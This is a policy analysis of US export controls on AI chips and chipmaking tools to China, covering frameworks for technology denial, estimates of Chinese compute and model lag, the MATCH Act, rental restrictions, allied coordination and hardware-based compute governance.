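Older frameworks mostly concern whether a control can keep a technology from the target. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a Stanford study from the late 1990s, sets three requirements for controls on powerful computers. Some important security problems must require such computers, a country of concern must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control feasible. An earlier Stanford study, which GAO discussed in 1998, aimed to identify the performance level below which computers had become too widespread to control at a reasonable cost.

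These tests would help an official discover that India could buy English processors. They would be little help in predicting what Indian buyers and suppliers would do next, which is what most of the seven conditions are about.

Goswami pays more attention to the target in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Takshashila Institution, 2026). The framework classifies denials by how much of the supply chain the denying countries control and how well they cooperate, and targets by their research ability and access to other partners. Denial works best when control and cooperation are high and the target has neither research ability nor partners. Goswami's examples are Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s and North Korea's attempts to make advanced chips, though Iraq also faced military attack.

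Goswami advises against complete denial unless the coalition controls a large share of world production, using 70 per cent as an illustration. For emerging technologies, Goswami suggests time limits of five to seven years when the target is good at research. This advice fits the cases of Iran's missiles and India's engine well. But a target's research ability is a poor guide when it cannot manufacture the product. Russia had capable processor designers, but losing access to a factory in Taiwan still stopped them.

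The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Goswami describes the chip controls on China in one place as strong on supply but weak on cooperation, and later says they seem at first to belong with the most effective denials because cooperation is strong. The two descriptions lead to different advice. Goswami expects China to reach parity within about a decade, but this forecast depends heavily on the comparison with India's space programme, which spent twenty years on a single engine even with Russian engines to study.

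In a shorter essay for the Takshashila Institution, Goswami argues that the American embargo of 1950 pushed China to align with the Soviet Union, and that the 156 industrial projects it received in return helped it build nuclear weapons by 1964. Soviet help was clearly important, but the two countries signed their alliance in February 1950, months before China entered the Korean War and Washington imposed the near-total embargo. The embargo therefore did not create the alliance, though it may have made China more dependent on its ally.

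Goswami recommends watching patents, research spending and international collaboration for early warnings that a target is adapting. These indicators could easily miss alignment. Domestic suppliers' research spending, for example, did not clearly rise after the "China rule" of 2007. A chipmaker could also let a toolmaker's engineers onto its production line at night without any of the three changing.

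### What to check before imposing a control

An analyst could first look for uses where buyers can accept an inferior domestic product without much harm. Chinese chipmakers could use such products on older production lines, and AI developers could use them for inference. Several such uses would let suppliers earn money and learn from faults long before their product matches the foreign one. If even the easiest use demands near-perfect performance, as with a rocket engine or a fighter, denial is less likely to produce a working substitute soon.

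The analyst next needs to examine the domestic product's list of parts. For each part the supplier cannot make, the analyst needs to know who sells it, how long existing stocks would last, and whether the proposed control would stop the sale. A control that removes the foreign product but leaves these parts available gives the domestic supplier customers it could serve. Taking the product apart is a more reliable way to identify these parts than relying on the supplier's statements about self-sufficiency.

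Trial records can show how close the domestic product is to being usable. The best sign is a repeat order from a private company that could have bought the foreign product, because subsidies or political pressure may explain a first order. Public tenders and suppliers' annual reports sometimes contain this information. If customers stopped after one trial, it would help to know whether the product failed or they saw no reason to continue while the foreign one was on sale, because denial could remove the second obstacle almost at once.

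The number of domestic suppliers matters as well as market size, because incompatible products split the orders. Foreign sellers outside the coalition also matter, as do large discounts from sellers inside it. Intel's offer to Tianhe-2 suggests that a foreign supplier may cut its price sharply to keep an important customer, and a ban would remove that competitor.

This assessment is more useful if the analyst records the scores and a forecast before the control takes effect. The forecast could state what share of orders domestic suppliers will win within three years, and in which uses. It should also cover similar products that the government decides not to control, so that later analysts have a comparison and do not have to rely on the cases people happen to remember.

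## Is a temporary lead worth a stronger rival industry?

The seven conditions help predict whether denial will bring a target's buyers and suppliers together, but not whether the denial will fail. A control can weaken the target for some years and leave it stronger afterwards, so whether the control succeeds depends on when the advantage matters.

### When the target catches up with where it would have been

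Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a target that can freely buy foreign chips has 80 per cent of the leader's compute every year. Controls cut that share to 20 per cent, but the target's own industry, which now has a captive market, adds 10 percentage points a year. In year six the target is back at 80 per cent, and after that it has more compute than it would have had without the controls.

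| Target's compute as a share of the leader's | Year 3 | Year 10 | Passes 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80% | 80% | – |
| Controls, gain of 10 points a year | 50% | 120% | Year 6 |
| Controls, gain of 5 points a year | 35% | 70% | Year 12 |
| Controls, gain of 10 points a year until supply stalls at 60% | 50% | 60% | Never |

The controls have worked if year three is decisive, because the target has 50 per cent instead of 80, but they have backfired badly if year ten is decisive, and the target has overtaken the leader. If the yearly gain is half as large, the controls still help the leader in year ten, but only by 10 points. And if domestic supply stalls at 60 per cent, perhaps because the target cannot make advanced lithography machines, denial never backfires, however closely buyers and suppliers work together.

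The target's loss lasts longer if total compute over the years matters more than compute in any one year. AI developers learn by running experiments, and they can't go back and run the ones they missed. In the example with a gain of 10 points a year, the target doesn't make up its accumulated loss until year twelve.

The example also attributes all of the target's progress to denial. If the target would have gained 2 points a year without controls, the crossing moves from year six to halfway through year eight.

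### How much compute China has

*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, with the same total peak processing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. Huawei provides about 80 per cent of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, so their combined output would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's.

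Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 0.5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That is 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but if Nvidia's output then doubled each year, Huawei would make 3 to 4.5 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2030.

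The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. By Epoch's figures, the same increase would bring Huawei close to Nvidia's expected output for 2028, so the council must have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's output.

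China has more compute than its own chip output would provide because it has also imported and smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China therefore has about 14 per cent as much as the United States. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

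Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which can be substantial in number. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, cites a report that ByteDance was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project with about 36,000 Nvidia B200s. By Nvidia's published specifications, those chips would provide roughly as much computing power as Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100 equivalents. Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

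China's 14 per cent is not far below the 20 per cent at which the example starts. But the October 2022 controls are now four years old, and the target in the example reaches 60 per cent by year four.

It is hard to gain on a leader whose computing power is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the leader's compute grew at that rate for six years, a target would have to increase its own nearly a thousandfold to go from 20 to 80 per cent of the leader's level.

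The example's 80 per cent is also much too high for China, because Chinese companies have less money to spend on chips. The Next Web (2026) reports that private AI investment in the United States is 23 times China's. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Yet those chips and China's own output combined would equal only about 18 per cent of what Nvidia makes this year.

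Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute, measured by electricity use, will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. The United States would then have a little under 70 per cent. China would therefore have about 22 per cent as much compute as the United States, and that ratio would be rising by roughly one and a half points a year. If the ratio would have been 30 per cent without the controls, which is only a guess, China would reach that level around 2037 at that rate. Measuring by electricity use also overstates China's compute, since Huawei's systems need more power for the same work.

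### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven. In spring 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

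In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in some coding tests. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI". The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on an index that gives a lot of weight to everyday work by AI agents, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index.

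Those figures show how long ago American models reached Kimi K3's level. Chinese developers may need longer than that to match the best American model of the time. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scaling01 estimated the delay at nearly nine months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months.

The American lead has probably grown since July. According to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in early December, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had widened from 12 to 18 points in just over a month.

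The Next Web reports that in March 2026 the American model scored 1,503 and its rival 1,464 on Arena, where users compare two models' answers. The reported difference of less than 3 per cent can make the gap look trivial, but the scale has no meaningful zero, so only the 39-point difference matters. It implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That margin is small, but it is weak evidence of how well the models do long or difficult work.

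If compute doubles every nine months, the United States reached China's current level about two years ago. Yet Chinese models are usually less than a year behind, so a large lead in compute seems to produce a much smaller lead in models. Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and learn from published research. They may also train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fudan University (2026).

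Benchmarks also miss some of the harm from a compute shortage, because they test how well a model works and not how many people can use it. Observatorio Global's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked enough computing power. Fedasiuk argues that the controls have slowed the expansion of Chinese AI without stopping its development.

### Could a short lead be decisive?

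Supporters of strict controls say that AI is improving so fast that even a short lead matters a great deal. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, thinks compute is likely the decisive factor. By scaling01's estimate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks more than three times as long. At half that pace, the same lead would less than double the length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

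The lead could also be self-reinforcing. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent. A company with more accelerators can run more AI researchers, and if they find better methods, the company moves further ahead. A rival with a strong chip industry in year ten might then be too late to catch up.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a temporary lead will bring a lasting advantage. The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war between the United States and China. It points out that better chips, aircraft and missile defences did not let the United States bring down Iran's government or keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Iran is an imperfect comparison, because supporters of controls are thinking of AI that can do research by itself. No country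 has had a lead in that kind of AI before, so supporters also have no past case in which one proved decisive.

The project also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain power mainly by using a technology throughout their economies, and less by inventing it first. China is trying to spread AI in this way. Its "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Running AI for a whole economy takes a lot of compute, so the controls could still hurt China if Ding is right. But the controls would then have to keep working for many years, which gives Chinese chipmakers more time to catch up.

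Nobody knows when the decisive period will come, or whether it will. The October 2022 controls are in their fifth year, so anyone who expected at the start that the third year would be decisive was wrong. Someone who predicts today that the decisive period is three years away may be right, since AI is now far more capable. But an argument that always puts the decisive period three years away cannot justify keeping the controls for a decade.

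### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States leads by selling to the whole world. In the Internet Governance Project's account of his position, sales to China pay for research and keep American companies at the centre of the supply chain. He also thought controls could not hold China back, because it could link many weaker chips together and run them on plentiful electricity.

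The coordination claim supports Huang. Chinese developers who work on Nvidia's chips help Nvidia by finding faults, and if they lose access to those chips, they help Huawei instead. Epoch thinks Chinese laboratories might even tell Huawei more about their models than secretive American ones tell Nvidia, although it considers this exchange to be at an early stage. Huawei is also making the switch easier with its Ascend 950, which, unlike earlier Ascend chips, includes hardware for the way CUDA programs run.

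The argument about revenue is weaker while chips are scarce. The high-bandwidth memory in a chip sold to China could go into one for an American customer, and even Nvidia is cutting the memory in a future flagship because memory is expensive and scarce. The affected American companies' revenue fell by 8.9 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the listed Chinese firms studied by Albertson and colleagues. The Internet Governance Project says the controls have cost American companies more than Chinese ones because the American companies lost far more market value, but they were worth far more to begin with.

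Huawei is also unlikely to set the world's standards soon. Its output is a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and demand at home is unmet, so it has few chips to export this decade.

Leverage is a stronger reason to sell. A country that depends on American chips has to consider what the US government might do in a crisis. In the example, a leader that knew year ten would be decisive could sell until year nine and then stop. The target would keep the chips it had bought but would have little industry of its own to replace them. This plan works only if the target does not prepare for the cut-off, and Chinese companies have had good reason to prepare since the ZTE ban in 2018.

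Huang's weakest premise is that Beijing would have let the dependence last. Beijing had wanted to end it since at least 2006, and when Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. The consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that Beijing faced a difficult choice between its immediate need for advanced chips and its longer-term plans. Beijing's distrust of American supply made that choice difficult.

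China wanted to end its dependence on American tools, but its factories kept buying them for more than a decade before 2018 despite official targets. Without the bans on ZTE and Huawei, the dependence might well have lasted through the 2020s. Huang's argument was therefore much better before 2018 than it is now, when Chinese buyers would remember the controls even if Washington lifted them.

Selling chips today might also fail to keep the Chinese industry weak. Beijing could let in more Nvidia chips for training and still reserve domestic ones for running models. China would then have more compute now and a protected chip industry for later. Japan did something similar when it bought American technology while limiting purchases of American computers.

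How much American chip sales would weaken Huawei depends heavily on Beijing's decisions. If Beijing let Chinese companies buy freely, they might choose Nvidia chips over Huawei's, and Huawei's software would improve more slowly.

### Who profits from each view

Nvidia would profit directly from more sales to China, as the Internet Governance Project acknowledges. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese AI developers, so they gain if those developers are short of compute. They would also face less competition for Nvidia's chips. Fudan University notes that Anthropic combined its complaint about distillation with an argument for chip controls.

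The American memory maker Micron has been a driving force behind a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, according to a Reuters article that the Internet Governance Project cites. Micron competes with CXMT and YMTC, which need those tools to expand.

Chinese companies are divided too. Huawei and the toolmakers gain customers when foreign products disappear, but they also lose access to parts and machines they need. Developers such as Moonshot mostly lose, because they have to turn users away while they wait for domestic chips.

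## How should compute controls take this into account?

A control on chips or tools changes Chinese demand for domestic products, and often how well Chinese suppliers can make them. A government that wants to limit China's compute without building up China's chip industry needs controls that weaken Chinese suppliers but send them few new customers. Such controls are hard to design because buyers who are denied foreign products turn to domestic suppliers.

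### Chips, tools and the parts inside tools

If Washington denies AI chips but still allows sales of chipmaking tools, Chinese AI developers have to buy from Huawei, and SMIC has the machines to make the chips they order. MITI wanted much the same for Japan's computer makers. If Washington denies tools too, SMIC makes fewer chips, but AMEC and Naura gain customers. If it also denies tool parts, AMEC and Naura build fewer machines, but Chinese makers of lenses, valves and bearings gain customers.

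Extending controls another step up the supply chain protects another group of Chinese suppliers, but these suppliers have smaller markets. A Chinese firm that made excellent vacuum valves could win only a tiny share of what China spends on chipmaking equipment, and might never recover what it spent learning to make them. Controls on parts should therefore produce less alignment than controls on finished chips, though nobody seems to have tested this.

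The order in which a government restricts technologies also matters. The United States restricted AI chips in October 2022 but high-bandwidth memory only in December 2024. During those two years, Chinese developers had a strong reason to buy domestic accelerators, and Chinese companies could still stockpile the foreign memory used in them. Most of Huawei's output this year probably depends on that stockpile.

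In 2024 Noon proposed that Washington put Chinese toolmakers, their subsidiaries and their suppliers on the Entity List, bar Americans from working with them and block American investment in them. Washington did part of this that December, when it listed Naura and several others. Chinese factories already wanted domestic tools, so listing the toolmakers gave the factories little extra reason to switch, but it made the tools harder to build. That makes it one of the better options for a government worried about alignment. It might have worked better before the toolmakers had spent years looking for substitutes for American parts.

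Governments can also restrict the servicing of machines that China already has. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff in Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the tools in the most advanced factories would stop working within a year without these staff. YMTC lost American servicing in 2022 and still relied on Lam's machines two years later, which suggests that some tools would last longer, though lithography machines may be harder to keep running.

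### Selling weaker chips in limited numbers

Keeping a weaker chip on sale gives Chinese buyers less reason to switch to domestic chips. Domestic suppliers can still make chips, but they lose orders and the feedback that comes with them. The drawback is that China gets more compute.

This policy works only if foreign sales are large. In the ten-buyer example, buyers stay with a foreign machine worth 80 only while at most two firms use the domestic one, so the foreign seller has to supply at least eight. If it supplies only five, the other five buy domestic machines, which are then worth 90, and the first five have reason to switch.

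Washington reportedly allowed China to buy at most a million H200 chips. That is about a quarter of the accelerators China would buy in a year at its early 2026 rate, though a larger share of the computing power. Even if Beijing had let them all in, Chinese companies would have needed other suppliers for most of their chips. A quota small enough to limit China's compute would therefore probably not keep customers away from Huawei.

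A seller trying to undercut Huawei would also lower its price, as Intel did to win the Tianhe-2 contract. Washington's tariff on the H200 raises the price instead, which makes it easier for Huawei to compete. The higher price hardly matters during a shortage, when buyers take whatever they can get, but it would if supply caught up with demand.

The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells, which are a generation newer than the H200. Negotiators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to Sen. Banks's office (2026). The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Chinese buyers would be even less sure of receiving the chips that Washington still allows, which would undermine the purpose of selling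 them.

### Renting out compute

A Chinese developer that rents the best American chips can use them only until the contract ends. Until then, it has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, so Huawei loses a demanding user. A sudden cut-off would also hurt it more than a developer that had bought its chips. But renting lets it train better models than it could on domestic hardware, and the Rhodium Group estimates that rentals greatly reduce the American lead in compute.

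The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule restricts these rentals. Its stated aim is to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

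Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires a licence when a data centre provides such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The limit is about 760 H100s by Nvidia's published specifications, and it applies to a whole data centre or to several that work together as one. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster nearly three times the limit, and ByteDance's reported project in Malaysia is more than a hundred times the limit.

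Smaller clusters can still run finished models for many users, so the rule mainly restricts training. Chinese developers have found training the hardest work to move to domestic chips, so in the short run the rule should hurt them more than it helps Huawei. But training is also where Huawei most needs experienced users, and it may gain some because of the rule. The first real evidence may come after 17 February 2027, the date by which data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence.

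### Giving notice

When a country threatens a control, buyers hoard foreign goods, which weakens the control. They also switch early to domestic suppliers, who then gain customers while they can still buy foreign parts themselves. YMTC did both. For the denying country, a long public threat is therefore probably the worst way to introduce a control.

BIS can act quickly. It filed the remote-access rule on 16 November, put it into effect three days later and is taking comments until January. Congress is much slower and has to act in public. The main bill on chipmaking tools, the MATCH Act, appeared in April 2026. Beijing publicly objected in July, when lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By early December, the bill had given Chinese chipmakers eight months' warning,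 and it would give allied governments another 150 days to act.

So far there is no clear sign of a rush to buy lithography machines. According to Manufacturing Dive, China accounted for about 30 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales last year. ASML expects about 20 per cent this year. At that share, it would sell less to China than last year unless its total sales grew by at least half. Chinese chipmakers may have done much of their hoarding in earlier years.

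### Acting alone or with allies

When the United States restricts exports alone, a Chinese factory that can no longer buy an American machine can often buy a Dutch or Japanese one. The factory then has less reason to try a Chinese machine, but the control also harms it less. If the Netherlands and Japan join in, both the harm and the incentive to try Chinese machines increase.

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) measured how much business moves to other countries. They examined monthly exports from the United States and six other suppliers between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared goods affected by four rounds of American controls on China with unaffected goods and with sales to other countries.

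| Exports to China | Estimated change after American controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | −21% |
| American chipmaking tools | No clear change |
| Chipmaking tools from the six other suppliers | +66%, about $11.5 billion a year |
| Chipmaking tools from the European Union | +139% |
| Chipmaking tools from Japan | +65% |

American tool exports did not clearly fall, so the foreign machines cannot simply have replaced American ones. The increase was much larger after the November 2023 controls than after the October 2022 ones, and Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese firms were preparing for tighter rules. But China was also building many factories for older chips. The study's method would count the extra machines for those factories as an effect of the controls, so the 66 per cent estimate is probably too high.

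The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to stop this shift to allied suppliers. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American restrictions are stricter than allies' and put American companies last. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. After that, Washington would apply its own to foreign machines that contain American technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

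The bill has become milder since April. Its first version set a presumption of denial on new machines, spare parts and servicing for every facility belonging to SMIC, Huawei, YMTC and several other Chinese companies. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that a later version still restricted ASML's immersion DUV machines throughout China. Under the terms reported in December, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines there but would not face an outright ban.

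On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so his support greatly improved the measures' chances of becoming law. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until next year.

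The Dutch government says it should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. EU trade ministers discussed transatlantic trade with the US trade representative on 30 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) sums up the European position on such controls as "agreed not imposed". dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU says it shares the American aim but warns against coercion. Brussels is also considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

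CoCom's members had disputes too, but they faced a common enemy. CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation* argues that Europe's main security problem today is Russia and that Washington has damaged the trust it would need for European cooperation on China. The MATCH Act would also cost Europe money. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that the bill could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent.

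ASML argues that a forced cut-off would speed up the development of Chinese tools, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. ASML would lose sales under the bill, but its prediction fits what happened in etching. Lithography is different because no Chinese immersion machine has yet been proven in a factory. A countrywide ban would give China's lithography companies eager customers, but China would build fewer new factories, and its other toolmakers would lose orders.

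### Changing the rules back and forth

When Washington bans a chip and then allows it again, buyers learn that it could repeat the ban. In the ten-buyer example, each firm will switch only after five others have if firms put the risk of a cut-off at 10 per cent, but after just two others have if they put it at 30 per cent.

Reversals should also make Chinese suppliers more cautious, because their protected market might disappear. But Beijing reduces that risk with its purchase quota for tools and its limits on imported chips. That leaves Chinese buyers with most of the uncertainty, which pushes them towards domestic products.

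The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the clearest example of a reversed policy besides the H20, which Washington banned and allowed again within months. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the new administration said it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that for 18 months it was unclear which parts still applied. No study has isolated how such changes affect Chinese buyers. H20 sales collapsed after Washington reversed its policy on the chip, but Beijing was discouraging purchases at the same time.

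Putting controls into law would make them harder to reverse. The MATCH Act as introduced would have ended the Commerce Department's discretion to license sales to the named companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. A permanent ban carries little risk of alignment when China is many years from making the product, but it guarantees Chinese suppliers a market when they are close. Washington could therefore make its bans permanent for the technologies that are hardest for China to make, and offer equally dependable terms for whatever it intends to keep selling.

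### What AI governance could lose

Governments may want to know who is training a very large AI model, either to enforce their own laws or to check that other countries are keeping an agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes 20 ways to do this through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. One of these is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. In one proposed design, the meter takes up only about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. But developing the meters would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four. If work started now, it would be finished between 2032 and 2034.

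Simpler checks may come sooner. The Chip Security Act, also proposed for the defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have some protection against diversion within a year of the Act becoming law. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic location checks, and that owners could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection. Nvidia has also announced that cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its tracking software.

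None of these measures covers Huawei's Ascend chips. A meter works only if the chip's designer includes it and the foundry makes it as designed. While Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, Washington can require such features without Beijing's agreement. Washington loses that power as they move to domestic chips. Tracking may also speed up the move, since Beijing already suspects that Nvidia's chips have security flaws.

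China's domestic supply of AI chips is small compared with Nvidia's but large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for more than 400 clusters like the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

Restricting rentals has a similar drawback. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from data such as power use and network traffic. It is 95 per cent accurate, but they have not properly tested it against customers trying to hide their activity. If a Chinese developer moves its work from a Malaysian data centre to one run by Huawei, foreign governments lose access to those records.

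A separate Chinese supply chain would not necessarily make a treaty impossible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that tracking new chips is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, because so few factories make them, and warns that production would become harder to track if it spread to more companies and countries. But China's supply chain is also concentrated, since Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures most of its output. Inspectors with access to SMIC's advanced factories and to the main memory makers could estimate how many accelerators China was producing. They would have much more trouble finding the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers have brought in without records.

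Inspectors would need chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, but the chips would not have to be tamper-proof. Beijing would still have to let the inspectors in. Huawei's new factories in Shenzhen would add more sites to watch, and Barnett expects that governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect. A separate supply chain therefore mainly reduces what Washington can impose by itself, and does less harm to a treaty that China wants.

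### Choosing an instrument

For each condition for alignment, the table lists the controls that give Chinese buyers and suppliers the least reason to work together. It leaves out the cost to allies and American companies. The examples come in pairs, first one where the condition holds and then one where it does not.

| Condition | If it holds | If it does not | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near product | Deny parts before the product, or keep a foreign version on sale in quantity | Deny the product | Etching tools; EUV machines |
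| Large home market | Do not expect a small import quota to prevent switching | Deny the product, since suppliers cannot easily recover their costs | AI accelerators; specialised tool parts |
| Full coverage | Control domestic suppliers' parts as well | Get other sellers' agreement first | Advanced production lines since 2023; older lines |
| Lasting denial | Keep permanent bans for what China cannot soon make | Offer dependable terms for what stays on sale | EUV machines; the H200 |
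| Available inputs | Avoid denying only the finished product | Keep denying the inputs, and act before buyers can stockpile them | Accelerators before December 2024; accelerators once foreign memory runs out |
| Strong organiser | Do not rely on sales to keep buyers, because the state can block them | Sell, since each buyer will choose for itself | China's limits on the H200; Indian institutes buying Crays |
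| Tolerant buyers | Sell or rent for those uses | Deny for those uses | Running AI models; training them |

Some of this advice conflicts. For example, renting out chips just for running models works only if the cloud company can tell whether a customer is training one.

Analysts could accept the same table and still choose different policies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that supports the MATCH Act, expects stronger tool controls to preserve the American lead in AI over the long term. Dutch members of parliament warn that the bill could undermine the advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Which policy is better depends largely on how soon China can make its own advanced lithography machines, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

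People also disagree about renting compute to Chinese developers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar calls remote access a loophole that China has exploited for years. The case for renting is that Washington could cut off the compute in a crisis. This argument holds only if Washington would do so, and if the compute Chinese developers lost would matter more than the models they had already trained.
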